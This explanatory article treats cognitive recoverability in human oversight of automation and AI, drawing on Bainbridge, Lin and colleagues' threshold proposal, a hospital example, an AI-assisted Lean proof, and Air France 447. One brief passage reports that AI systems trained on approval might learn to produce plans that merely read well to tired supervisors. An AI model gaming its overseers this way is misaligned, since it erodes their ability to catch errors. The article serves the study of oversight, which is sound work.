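# Cognitive recoverability: regaining understanding after AI-assisted decision systems fail

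## Regaining understanding after automation fails: terms and an example

Cognitive recoverability is a person's ability to rebuild a working understanding of a task, in the time available, when automation fails, stops or is disputed. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, proposed it as necessary for human supervision of AI. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have asked since at least the early 1980s why people who supervise an automatic system can struggle so badly when they have to take over from it. They first studied chemical plants, power stations and cockpits. The same question now arises wherever software recommends a decision and a person is responsible for it.

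### An invented example

In a hypothetical hospital, software ranks the forty patients on a ward every hour by their risk of becoming critically ill within a day, using pulse, breathing, blood pressure, age and blood tests. At night, the nurse in charge sends the only doctor on duty to the patients in that order. The rankings have been good for two years, and better than the nurses' own used to be.

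One night the connection to the laboratory breaks, and the software fills in a normal value for every missing blood test. Nothing on the screen looks odd, and most of the list looks much as it did the night before, but a man in bed 14 drops from third place to thirty-first. His blood shows a serious infection, though his pulse and blood pressure are still close to normal.

### Four kinds of failure

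The failure on this ward is a silent error, meaning that the system keeps running but its output is wrong. Before the nurse can respond, she has to discover the failure, and her only evidence is a mismatch between the list and something she knows from elsewhere, such as a colleague's remark that the man in bed 14 looks grey.

A blank screen would have been easier to notice. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and flight decks, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that complete breakdowns are relatively easy to identify and concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously". But even if the screen had gone blank, the nurse would still have had to rank forty patients after two years without ranking a full ward.

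Performance can also decline slowly. Suppose the hospital opens a transplant unit, and over eight months the patients on the ward come to differ from the ones whose records the developers used. The ranking loses a little accuracy each month, so nobody can identify a night when it failed. Bainbridge described a similar problem in process plants, where an automatic controller can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it, so that operators see the trend only when it is beyond control. Engineers of her day listed "graceful degradation", which means getting worse gradually instead of collapsing, among the advantages of people over machines. She advised against copying it in computers because it makes failure harder for a supervisor to spot.

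Finally, someone entitled to an explanation may challenge the result. The family of the man in bed 14 asks why he waited six hours for a doctor. They could ask this even if the software had worked perfectly, and then the failure would be that the hospital could not explain what it did. The nurse has to reconstruct a past decision for other people from whatever evidence remains. Bainbridge foresaw a smaller version of this problem, in which an operator who disagrees with a computer cannot trace back through its steps to find where the disagreement begins, because the computer decides by methods and at a speed that the operator cannot follow.

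Such challenges can continue after the system is switched off. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes how the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit applications as possible fraud, with dual nationality as one of its risk factors. A parliamentary committee concluded in 2020 that the agency had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The algorithm was out of use by then, but switching it off had not resolved anything for the people it had flagged.

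### Four things that can come back

After automation fails, "recovery" can mean restoring the service, control of the process, the quality of the decisions, or the person's understanding. Any of these can be restored without the others.

At four in the morning a technician restarts the software, which restores the laboratory connection and corrects the ranking. The service has recovered, but nobody has learned that for some hours the software treated missing results as normal. So nobody checks which patients the doctor passed over, and the nurse will rely on the list next week as she did before.

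She might instead have switched the ranking off and sent the doctor where she thought best. That would have given her control, but after two years without practice she might have made worse choices than the faulty ranking did. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat control and understanding as separate conditions that a supervisor has to meet. They call the first "causal power", the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects, and the second "epistemic access", which means knowing enough about the situation to tell that there is a risk and which action would reduce it. A supervisor with a working stop button has causal power but may still not know when to press it.

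Good decisions can return without the nurse understanding any more than she did before. An experienced colleague from intensive care looks over the ward and puts the patients in a sensible order, and the nurse follows that order as she used to follow the screen. The nurse can also regain understanding without decisions improving. She compares two printed laboratory reports with the list and works out what has gone wrong, but hospital rules allow only a manager to override the ranking, and the manager isn't answering the phone. The doctor therefore keeps going to the wrong patients even though the nurse understands the fault.

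*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) separates understanding a phenomenon from understanding how an AI generates its outputs. The two are easy to confuse. A nurse who learns that the software fills gaps with normal values understands the software better, but she does not yet know which of her forty patients is in danger. Cognitive recoverability is about understanding the task, here the patients, and knowledge of the software matters to the extent that it helps her understand them again.

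Her competence also does not return as soon as the machine is switched off. Frimpong argues that organisations tend to expect it to, and he calls the judgement and expertise that stay missing after a system is withdrawn "capability debris". His support is mostly earlier research on automation. For one of his own cases, a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, he concedes that no independent account shows what became of the recruiters' judgement afterwards. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes holding the position of decision-maker from having the competence it requires. Switching off the ranking puts the nurse back in that position within a second, but according to the paper, only sustained practice restores competence that has worn away. That is plausible, but how much wears away, and how quickly, has to be measured.

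### What happens to the person

A *mental model* is a person's understanding of how a task or system works, which they use to explain and predict events. The nurse's mental model includes the ranking's dependence on blood tests but not the rule about missing ones, so she has no reason to suspect the night's list. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, Wickens (2021) counts such mismatches between a person's model and the system among the failures of automation, alongside software bugs and dead batteries. His example is the Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which the automation behaved in ways that people with a different model of its logic did not expect.

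*Situation awareness* is knowing what is happening now, what it means and what is likely to happen soon. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes these three levels as perception, comprehension and projection, following the usual definition by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. For bed 14, that would mean seeing the laboratory result, recognising an infection, and expecting the man's blood pressure to fall before morning. The National Academies contrast this constantly updated picture with mental models, which are more general and change less. For example, a nurse just back from three weeks' holiday still has her mental model but no situation awareness.

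Someone is *out of the loop* when they have supervised automation so passively that they no longer follow what it is doing. Wickens divides the resulting problems into failing to notice that something is wrong and failing to understand what it is. He attributes the second partly to the generation effect, the finding that people remember what they worked out or did themselves better than what they were given. A nurse who ordered the list herself can probably say at midnight why bed 14 came third, while one who read it off a screen may not remember that it did.

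*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a system without checking, either by accepting its advice or by overlooking problems it misses. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) adds that this tendency can persist even when other information contradicts the system. The nurse shows automation bias if she hears that the man looks grey but still sends the doctor to the patient at the top of the list. *Complacency* is lax monitoring of a system that has so far been reliable, as when the nurse stops glancing at laboratory reports because the ranking is always fine.

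The literature does not draw a firm boundary between automation bias and complacency. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) linked automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice, whereas an earlier review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), attributed errors of both omission and commission to automation bias. The review also reported that complacency affects experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome it, and that it arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention. Tasks compete in this way during a night shift on a full ward.

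*Deskilling* is the loss of a person's ability at a task because a machine has been doing it. Wickens's everyday example is finding that you have forgotten long division when the calculator fails. Deskilling takes longer to fix than the other problems. A remark from a colleague can end a lapse of attention, and a nurse who has lost track of the ward can walk round it, but neither will restore a lost skill.

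### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge explained why these losses should be expected from automation that works well. She argued that designers may regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove that person from the system. But designers make errors too, and those errors can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection with little support for doing them. Broadly, the operator has to monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, either take over or call somebody who can.

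Taking over manual control requires practised skill. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level with few actions and no overshoot, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. This skill deteriorates without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring the automatic system may have become a novice. Such an operator also has trouble telling whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Something is probably already wrong with the process when a person takes over, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

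Bainbridge divided the knowledge needed to work out what is wrong into two parts. One is long-term knowledge of how the process behaves. People acquire it only by using it and seeing the results, and retrieve it efficiently only if they use it often, so classroom teaching without practical exercises has little lasting effect. She passed on a concern that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The other part is a picture of the present state of the process, made up of predictions and decisions already worked out. This picture takes time to build, so anyone who must act at once has very little to act on. She noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the plant.

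The operator's remaining task is monitoring. Vigilance studies going back to 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a source effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms can replace constant watching, but someone then has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also cannot check the computer's decisions one by one, because it was installed to decide better or faster than they can. They can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, even though human judgement was thought inadequate for the task in the first place.

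So automation takes over the easy parts of a job, leaves the person the rare and difficult parts, and removes the daily work that would have prepared them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. Simulators can't reproduce unforeseen faults, so training for extreme situations would have to teach general strategies rather than set responses. At one plant she knew of, operators had found their own solution, switching the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present.

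Her paper draws on other people's studies and on knowledge of industrial plants, and it contains no experiment on how fast understanding decays. Later authors have nonetheless found that her argument fits AI. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) describes her warnings as still relevant and adds five new ironies, including the difficulty of understanding AI at all. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarize her argument as "oversight degrades the overseer" and apply it to AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps with little direct human involvement.

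It is less certain how much this affects the nurse, because what a person loses depends on what work the automation leaves them. Ranking patients requires no fine manual control, and she still spends her nights among sick people, so she has given up only comparing them all with one another. Bainbridge allowed for such cases, writing that where alarms are frequent, operators get plenty of experience of thinking about the process as a normal part of the job.

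The time available also matters. Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when not rushed, but much less effective under time pressure. She thought it was no use relying on a person to handle faults that develop within seconds. The response had to be automatic and reliable, and if engineers could not achieve that and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Where a process can safely be left for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening. The nurse has perhaps a few hours before the infection in bed 14 becomes an emergency, and weeks to prepare an answer for the family. The question in each case is what a person must still know and how fast they must be able to use it.

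## The proposal: a minimum level of human understanding

Lin and colleagues propose that anyone responsible for an AI-assisted decision must keep a minimum understanding of the task, below which their supervision becomes a formality. The ten authors posted the argument on 31 January 2026 as a position paper, which defends a view and need not report an experiment. They worry most about AI that delivers a complete, fluent and usually correct result. They expect the quality of the work to rise while the user's understanding of it declines, and they call this divergence the Capability–Comprehension Gap.

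They make four claims:

- Understanding decays when a way of working suppresses active reasoning.
- Oversight collapses once understanding falls below a threshold.
- Having a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what the system does, is not enough unless that person could recover an understanding of the task.
- Recoverability needs interface design and institutional support together, because a well-designed screen does little for someone whose employer counts only finished cases.

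### How understanding might wear away

A hypothetical programmer looks after the part of an online shop that pays refunds. She used to write this code herself, which forced her to make decisions, such as what should happen if the bank does not reply. Now an AI writes the code and she reads it. In the mechanism that Lin and colleagues propose, the trouble starts when the user moves from constructing answers to judging them. She can recognise code as reasonable even if she could not have written it.

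Fluent output then makes her stop checking sooner, because tidy code with sensible comments looks like the work of a careful colleague. She also loses intermediate checkpoints, because the AI delivers all the code at once. When she wrote the code by hand, she ran it half-finished, and if it paid out the wrong amount, she learned that she had misunderstood something.

Meanwhile, unexamined assumptions accumulate. Suppose the AI writes code on the assumption that the bank always responds within thirty seconds, and the next two features depend on that assumption. When the bank takes longer one afternoon and the shop starts paying some customers twice, the programmer does not know that the assumption exists.

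Some programmers call this condition cognitive debt. Willison (2026) uses the term for when AI has sped up development so much that people no longer have a robust mental model of their own software. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) models the idea formally. Each person has a stock of cognitive capital, *k*, their unaided ability to reason and verify, and a stock of debt, *b*, the AI-assisted outputs they could not reproduce, verify or correct alone. In each period the person chooses *a*, the share of demanding steps to hand to the AI, and *x*, the amount of deliberate practice, which reduces *b*. Someone who uses AI only as a tutor or checker, and still does the reasoning, has an *a* of zero.

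These are only definitions, but they give researchers something to measure. Lin and colleagues illustrate their idea with a curve that isn't based on data.

Their claim that users' mental models "deteriorate" is also stronger than it may look. *The generative paradox* (2026) separates three outcomes that are easy to confuse. The programmer might produce better code with AI and learn nothing from it, she might learn less than she would have by writing the code herself, or she might lose an ability she once had. Only the last is deterioration, and researchers can show it only by testing the same people before and after they use AI, preferably alongside others who work without it.

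*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites aviation research in which skills that pilots seldom practised got worse in automated cockpits, especially cognitive skills such as navigation and recalling procedures. Evidence about conversational AI can be harder to interpret. In an experiment reported in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people played a game with an AI's help and finished with an average of 27.26 of the 64 discs, against 21.52 for 100 people who played without it. The difference shrank in later rounds without AI. People who had done better with the AI tended to do worse without it, with a rank correlation of −0.307. That fits a gap between assisted performance and a person's own ability, but it does not show that anyone got worse, because weaker players may have relied on the AI more.

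*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) argues that several things about a person can change at once and in different directions. A single curve may therefore be the wrong way to represent these changes. The programmer, for example, might get worse at tracing a fault through code and better at specifying what the code should do.

### The threshold and its three capacities

Lin and colleagues begin their definition with Functional Cognitive Integrity. This is a person's capacity to maintain and update a mental model of the task, including the logic of the domain, the behaviour of the system and the limits within which it can operate. The Cognitive Integrity Threshold is the least amount of this that a person needs, in a particular domain, role and deployment, to sustain three capacities for oversight:

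- *Verification capacity* is the ability to find errors in an output by trying to prove it wrong, for example by spotting a step that nothing supports or a contradiction beneath fluent wording.
- *Reconstruction capacity* is the ability to rebuild the reasoning, with its trade-offs, dependencies and assumptions, in limited time and without the system's summary.
- *Boundary awareness* is the ability to recognise missing evidence, ambiguity or dangerous uncertainty, and to stop or escalate.

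Under the proposal, strength in one capacity cannot offset failure in another. For example, any of three nurses might be in charge of the hospital ward on the night when the software fills in normal values for missing blood tests. Each has only two of the capacities.

The nurse who lacks verification capacity could rank the whole ward herself and knows when to call a senior doctor, but she does not realise that the grey-looking man in bed 14 contradicts the list, so she does neither. The nurse who lacks reconstruction capacity notices the contradiction and calls for help, but until help comes she cannot say whom the doctor should see next. The nurse who lacks boundary awareness also notices the contradiction and draws up a new order from the charts. She does not realise that the laboratory has sent no results for hours, so her order has the same gap as the software's.

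A test that averaged the three capacities might pass all three nurses. Under Lin and colleagues' rule all three fail, because a supervisor has to reach the minimum on each capacity separately. Lin and colleagues sensibly warn against relying on a total score, but their rule is too strict for people who work in teams. If a colleague who can rank the ward answers the second nurse's call within five minutes, the nurse's boundary awareness has made up for her missing reconstruction capacity. In their research agenda, Lin and colleagues say that cognitive integrity should also count as a collective property, spread across roles and routines, but they do not explain how that fits with a rule that prevents one capacity from making up for another.

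The paper also uses "threshold" in two senses. It can mean a pass mark, like the eyesight standard for drivers, which is useful even though eyesight gets worse gradually. It can also mean a level of understanding below which oversight suddenly stops working. The claim that oversight collapses depends on the second sense, but the paper has no measurements that show such a level exists. Most of its recommendations would make just as much sense with a pass mark.

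The paper is also unclear about how much a person must be able to reconstruct. The abstract says the threshold "does not require full reasoning reconstruction", but the body lists reconstruction under time pressure as one of the three capacities and says that oversight depends on a person being able to replicate the system's reasoning. These statements are compatible if the person has to rebuild only the main structure. Elsewhere the paper calls for the "minimal invariants and relationships" relevant to oversight and says that full mastery of the task is unnecessary. On that reading, the nurse has to know which signs should put a patient near the top and be able to find the few patients who have them, without having to recalculate forty risk scores.

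The abstract also gives a different list of three. It keeps verification capacity but replaces the other two capacities with comprehension-preserving interaction and institutional support. The list in the body is more coherent, because these two replacements are ways of protecting a person's understanding rather than parts of it.

Lin and colleagues never define recoverability separately. The closest they come is asking whether the user can still reason when assistance is absent, delayed or contested. This does not distinguish what a person still knows from what they could work out again. A nurse just back from holiday might fail a test on the ward's patients, then pass it after spending an hour walking round the beds. Whether her understanding is recoverable depends on whether she has that hour.

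Fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory led the research institute Data & Society (2026) to a different list. It found that effective oversight of AI agents requires adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention. In Lin and colleagues' list, verification and reconstruction are mental abilities, and the third capacity is largely one too. A programmer could have all three and still fail as a supervisor because the agent's actions never appeared on her screen. However, the fieldwork list does not explicitly require her to be able to do any of the reasoning herself if the agent stopped.

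### Automation bias, complacency and deskilling

Lin and colleagues distinguish the threshold from these three related ideas. Automation bias and complacency concern how a person behaves towards a system, whereas the threshold concerns what the person could do if they tried. A new employee can be alert and suspicious of every recommendation and still be below the threshold, because they do not know enough to tell good ones from bad. An experienced doctor who approves a bad recommendation at the end of a long shift may be well above it.

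Deskilling is closer, because people who lose a skill can also lose understanding. But someone can stop doing a task and still be able to supervise it. Lin and colleagues accept that technology has always taken over human work, and they do not want people to go back to doing everything by hand. A programmer who has forgotten the exact commands of a language may still know why the refund code must never pay twice, and so may still be able to oversee it.

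They also argue that people who lose understanding aren't being negligent, because this loss is predictable when their work rewards them for accepting finished answers.

The separation is not entirely clean, because the authors include an attitude in one of the capacities. They write that an operator who loses the "disposition to challenge the output" has become a spectator, but someone with automation bias also lacks this disposition. A test of verification capacity would therefore have to distinguish people who cannot find an error from those who do not look for one, since the first group needs knowledge and the second may need a different routine or more time.

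### A worked example from software

To apply the threshold to a job, Lin and colleagues ask what the responsible person must still understand, how to check that understanding without AI assistance, and what it looks like when the understanding is lost. They answer these questions for software engineering, healthcare and education. Their answers for software engineering apply easily to the programmer who looks after refunds.

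She must still understand the code's assumptions, invariants and possible failures, and the intent and trade-offs behind its design. An invariant is something that must always be true, for example that the shop never refunds more than the customer paid. The code can fail if the bank pays a refund but its confirmation gets lost, because the program then tries again and pays twice. One trade-off is between retrying at once, which is quicker for customers, and waiting for confirmation, which is safer for the shop.

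The proposal includes four checks, which a developer completes without AI. In a walkthrough based on invariants, she goes through the code and shows where it prevents an excessive refund. In a bug-injection test, a colleague secretly removes that protection and she has to work out what is wrong. Before she extends the code, for example to allow refunds on part of an order, she has to explain the reasons for the design. After a real incident, she traces the causes back, for example from a customer who received two payments to a confirmation that never arrived.

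The first sign of collapse is that debugging turns into "re-delegation", where the developer can only pass the error message back to the AI and ask for another version. The other two signs are that hidden faults go unnoticed and that the design drifts until the software is hard to maintain or to repair after an incident.

Re-delegation on its own is weak evidence of collapse. If the AI usually fixes the fault, handing it over is often sensible, even for someone who could find it herself. It becomes a problem when the AI's third attempt has failed, customers are still receiving double payments and she has no other way to proceed. The bug-injection test is useful because it can show beforehand whether she could find a fault without the AI. But Lin and colleagues do not say how many planted bugs she should find or how much time she should have.

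### Objections and replies

The paper seems to have drawn little published criticism so far. It answers several objections, including the view that explanations from the system would be enough. It rejects this view because people may ignore, misread or over-trust explanations.

Lin and colleagues address the objection that better AI will make human understanding unnecessary. They reply that a system with fewer failures gives people fewer chances to practise, so oversight becomes more fragile while rare, serious failures remain possible. This repeats Bainbridge's argument, which is a good one if people improve outcomes by stepping in, but they don't show in their reply that this happens.

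Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 10 wrong. Its supervisor catches 5 of those errors but also wrongly overrules one in every 200 correct decisions, or about 50. The supervisor does more good than harm only if a missed error is, on average, more than ten times as harmful as a wrongly overruled decision. That may well be true in a hospital or a power station, but somebody has to show it for each use.

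Mitchell and colleagues add a reason to doubt that AI will keep improving on its own. Developers often train systems on people's approval, so if tired supervisors approve whatever reads well, the systems may learn to produce plans that read well. The argument is weaker where developers train on feedback from other AI systems instead, a shift that Mitchell and colleagues also mention.

*Understanding-First AI Engineering* takes the objection more seriously by considering tasks in which AI both produces and checks results more reliably than a person could. It argues that people would still need understanding to decide what they want, deliberate about shared priorities and satisfy their curiosity. These reasons are probably a safer defence of human understanding in the long run, but they don't support the threshold. Lin and colleagues want understanding so that someone can catch and repair mistakes,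 and that reason no longer applies in these tasks.

One objection is that people will adapt. Users learned when to trust search engines, so perhaps they will learn when to trust AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues discuss this objection, but Lin and colleagues do not. The reply is that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent carries out a plan of many steps that the user has to follow and authorise while it is running. That is harder, but people may still adapt, and part of the evidence for this difficulty is people's own reports that they find it hard to pay attention.

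Lin and colleagues reject the objection that training and professionalism are sufficient. They argue that skill cannot offset a way of working that discourages reasoning, even among professionals. Earlier research on complacency supports them, since it found the problem in experts as well as novices. But they also recommend a good deal of training. They call the capacity for oversight a "perishable skill" and want regular drills with the AI switched off. They therefore have reason to reject only one-time training.

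Research on a different kind of training suggests how quickly the benefit might fade. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) reports a meta-analysis of 37 studies of workplace programmes that teach people to cope with stress and disruption. The overall effect was small, at 0.21 standard deviations. It was 0.26 soon after the programme and 0.07 at later follow-up. Coping with stress is a different skill from reconstructing a decision, so we can infer little from these figures about how long a nurse would remember how to rank a ward. But they are a reason to test her again later.

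**It slows things down.** Lin and colleagues reply that they are not against efficiency and that light interventions suited to the context can often preserve enough understanding. This is their weakest reply, because they give no estimate of the time involved and acknowledge that people bypass checks that burden them too much. Users may also dislike checks that work. In an experiment that Liu and colleagues describe, designs that made people think harder reduced over-reliance but received lower ratings.

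To limit the burden, Lin and colleagues suggest interrupting users only when a case is new, uncertain or high-stakes. On the hospital ward, the list looked normal on the night of the fault, so a prompt triggered by novelty or uncertainty might never have appeared. The stakes on a ward are always high, so a prompt triggered by stakes would appear every hour, and nurses would soon learn to click through it. Occasional drills avoid both problems because they don't depend on the system detecting that something is wrong, but they take staff time.

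One objection is that the threshold is too abstract. The authors reply that they left it abstract so that each field can fill in the details, and that it forces institutions to be specific where they now ask vaguely for "human oversight". The software example partly supports this, since an employer can learn from it what sort of test to run. But it doesn't include a passing standard, and without one nobody can say whether a person is above the threshold.

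*AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) offers a more testable requirement, which it calls the "capability residual". Whoever relies on a human ability must have evidence of it, and must state the task, the criteria for success, the help allowed and the timing. For the nurse, this might mean ranking ten patients from paper charts in fifteen minutes, with the three sickest among her first four. These numbers are invented, and a hospital would have to justify its own, but the test would have a clear pass or fail result. A pass would show only what she can do that day. The hospital would have to test her again later to see whether she retains the ability, and would need a suitable comparison to tell whether the AI caused any decline.

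### A proof that machines can check and people cannot yet reconstruct

The proposal assumes that a person who cannot rebuild the reasoning behind a result has no sound basis for approving it. Mathematics now has a counterexample. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that versions in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages.

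The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how mathematicians and programmers established within a day that the proof was correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Explaining its new ideas was left for later.

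The explanation is taking longer. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Tao (2026) listed three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were and put this one last. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran his own machine checks, which all passed, and wrote a 265-page guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others but proves none of them outright, so readers must still rely on the Lean code for the central part of the argument.

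The people who certified the proof were below Lin and colleagues' threshold because they could not reconstruct its reasoning, yet they had excellent grounds for accepting it. Sound approval therefore does not always require reconstructing the reasoning, and verification can sometimes substitute for it.

This depends on conditions that most decisions do not meet. The hypothesis has a short, exact statement that experts can read, and the checkers are far simpler than the proof they check. Nobody has an exact statement of what it means to rank forty patients correctly, so no program can certify that the ward's list is right. Even in mathematics, a check covers only the proof given to the machine. Torres describes an analysis of another AI result, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, which found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written proof published with it, so anyone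 who studied the written version would have been learning an argument that the machine had not checked.

Unlike the nurse, mathematicians also have time to work out why a proof is true, because a correct proof stays correct in the meantime. That work has already become easier. On 25 November another team at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it the next day.

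## Air France Flight 447: four minutes without an understanding of the situation

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had a little over four minutes to work out what was happening to their aircraft, and they never did. The Airbus A330, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Inconsistent speed measurements, probably due to ice, had caused the autopilot to disconnect. The engines and flight controls worked normally throughout, and the icing affected each pilot's speed display for about a minute at most.

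The main account is the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French bureau that investigates air accidents. The BEA investigates to improve safety and does not assign blame. It had recordings of the pilots' voices, their control inputs and many of the instrument readings. But nobody on board survived, so any account of what the pilots believed is an inference.

### Unreliable airspeed and stall

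An airliner measures its speed through the air with Pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow. At high altitude, ice crystals can collect in the tubes faster than the heaters melt them. The indicated speed then drops, usually for a minute or two, even though the aircraft is flying as fast as before. Pilots call this unreliable airspeed. They can fly safely without a speed reading because a known nose angle and engine power give a predictable speed. The procedure is to switch off the automatic systems and set the angle and power, first from memory and then from a table.

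A stall in flight is a loss of lift, not an engine stopping. It happens when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, the *angle of attack*, becomes too large for the air to flow smoothly over the wing. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The angle of attack differs from the angle of the nose above the horizon. If an aircraft with its nose 15 degrees up is falling fast enough, its angle of attack can be 40 degrees. In high-altitude cruise, an A330's angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the level that sets off the stall warning.

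Normally the A330's computers prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the control stick all the way back. When the computers reject the speed measurements, they switch to a backup mode called alternate law, in which they no longer prevent a stall and the pilots have only a warning.

### The first 46 seconds

Shortly after 2:00 Universal Time, the captain left the cockpit to rest. The copilot in the right seat, who had 2,936 hours of flying experience, was at the controls. The copilot in the left seat, who had 6,547 hours, was monitoring. It was night, and they were at 35,000 feet in cloud and light turbulence.

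At 2:10:05 an alarm sounded and the autopilot disconnected. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The indicated altitude also fell, by about 300 feet, because the computers use the measured speed to correct it. The aircraft began to roll to the right. The copilot responsible for flying took over, made large control movements to stop the roll and pulled the nose up.

The BEA thinks that the alarm alerted the pilots before they noticed the speeds, and that the flying copilot may have been trying to regain the 300 feet the aircraft appeared to have lost. To realise that it had not descended that far, he would have had to know that a blocked probe also distorts the altitude reading. In the BEA's simulation, when the pilot left the controls alone, the aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its nose angle and altitude changed little.

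Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the monitoring copilot said "we've lost the speeds" and noted the change to alternate law. The pilots had identified the main symptom, but neither called for the corresponding procedure. Both had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator some months earlier, but without the fault messages that now filled the central display. Several computers had detected that the speeds were wrong, yet the messages listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. One message gave a maximum speed but none gave a minimum, which could have suggested that the danger was flying too fast.

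While the monitoring copilot read out the messages, the nose rose to 11 degrees and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. The displays showed the climb, and the monitoring copilot noticed it. He told the flying copilot several times to descend. The flying copilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing. They seem to have missed that an aircraft at that height can climb so steeply only by losing speed. When the left speed display recovered at 2:10:36, it showed that they had lost about 50 knots.

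The monitoring copilot then switched his colleague's display to another source of speed data. This was reasonable, but the new source was still faulty and the old one was about to recover, so the switch prolonged the false reading.

### The stall warning

At 2:10:51 a synthetic voice began repeating "stall", followed by a chirping sound. The warning lasted 54 seconds. Within a few seconds the aircraft was probably also shaking from buffet, which occurs when air separates from the wing. The flying copilot applied full power, part of the response he had learned for low altitude, but kept raising the nose. About fifteen seconds into the warning, all three speed displays showed 185 knots, so the original fault was over. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

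Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning. The BEA gives several possible reasons and does not choose between them. Another alarm had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds, and people under a heavy workload can fail to notice sounds. Two brief stall warnings just after the autopilot disconnected may also have made the long one seem false.

The flying copilot may have believed that they were going too fast. Fifty-one seconds into the stall warning he said "I have the impression we have speed", then cut the power to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. He could hear rushing air and feel the plane shaking. Around the start of the warning, his speed reading had just jumped back up, so an arrow on the display had probably indicated acceleration. The copilots had learned in theoretical training that such shaking, called buffet, could mean either a stall or excessive speed. On the A330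 it occurs only near a stall, and knowing this would have let them connect the shaking to the warning.

He may also have been following the flight director, a pair of crossbars that show a pilot where to point the nose. The crossbars had disappeared along with the airspeed readings, then came back automatically in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. As a result, they indicated that he should raise the nose while the stall warning was sounding. Under the unreliable-airspeed procedure, he would have switched them off. He may have shared a common belief that this aircraft could not stall, which was true only in its normal mode.

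### The captain's return

The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, although the stall was getting worse. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees, and the measured speeds had dropped below 60 knots. Below that speed, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and turned off the warning. The designers chose this because the sensors need enough airflow to work and bad readings could cause false alarms.

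The copilots told the captain that they had lost control and had tried everything. He had almost 11,000 hours of experience, but he had not seen the climb, and the altitude was still close to what it had been when he left the cockpit. He needed to ask what had happened but had hardly any time to do so.

The stall warning had also become misleading. When the flying copilot lowered the nose, the measured speed rose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by pulling the nose up, which made the warning stop. To interpret this correctly, the pilots had to know that the warning could stop during a stall because the system had no valid measurement.

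The BEA thinks that by 2:12 only an extremely determined crew with a good understanding of the situation could perhaps have recovered. The recordings end at 2:14:28, with the nose still 16 degrees up and the aircraft descending at almost 11,000 feet a minute.

### Cockpit design and training

The pilots could have inferred the stall from the raised nose and very rapid descent, which the instruments showed for much of the fall. But the cockpit had no direct display of the angle of attack, and the marker on the speed scale that normally shows where a stall begins had disappeared when the computers rejected the speeds. The only unambiguous warning left was a sound, and pilots get most of their information by sight. Neither pilot could easily see how the other was moving his control stick.

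The BEA took these design problems as seriously as the pilots' errors. It recommended that regulators consider requiring an angle-of-attack display and a specific message for faulty speed readings. It also asked for reviews of how the flight director returns automatically and how the stall warning works at very low speeds.

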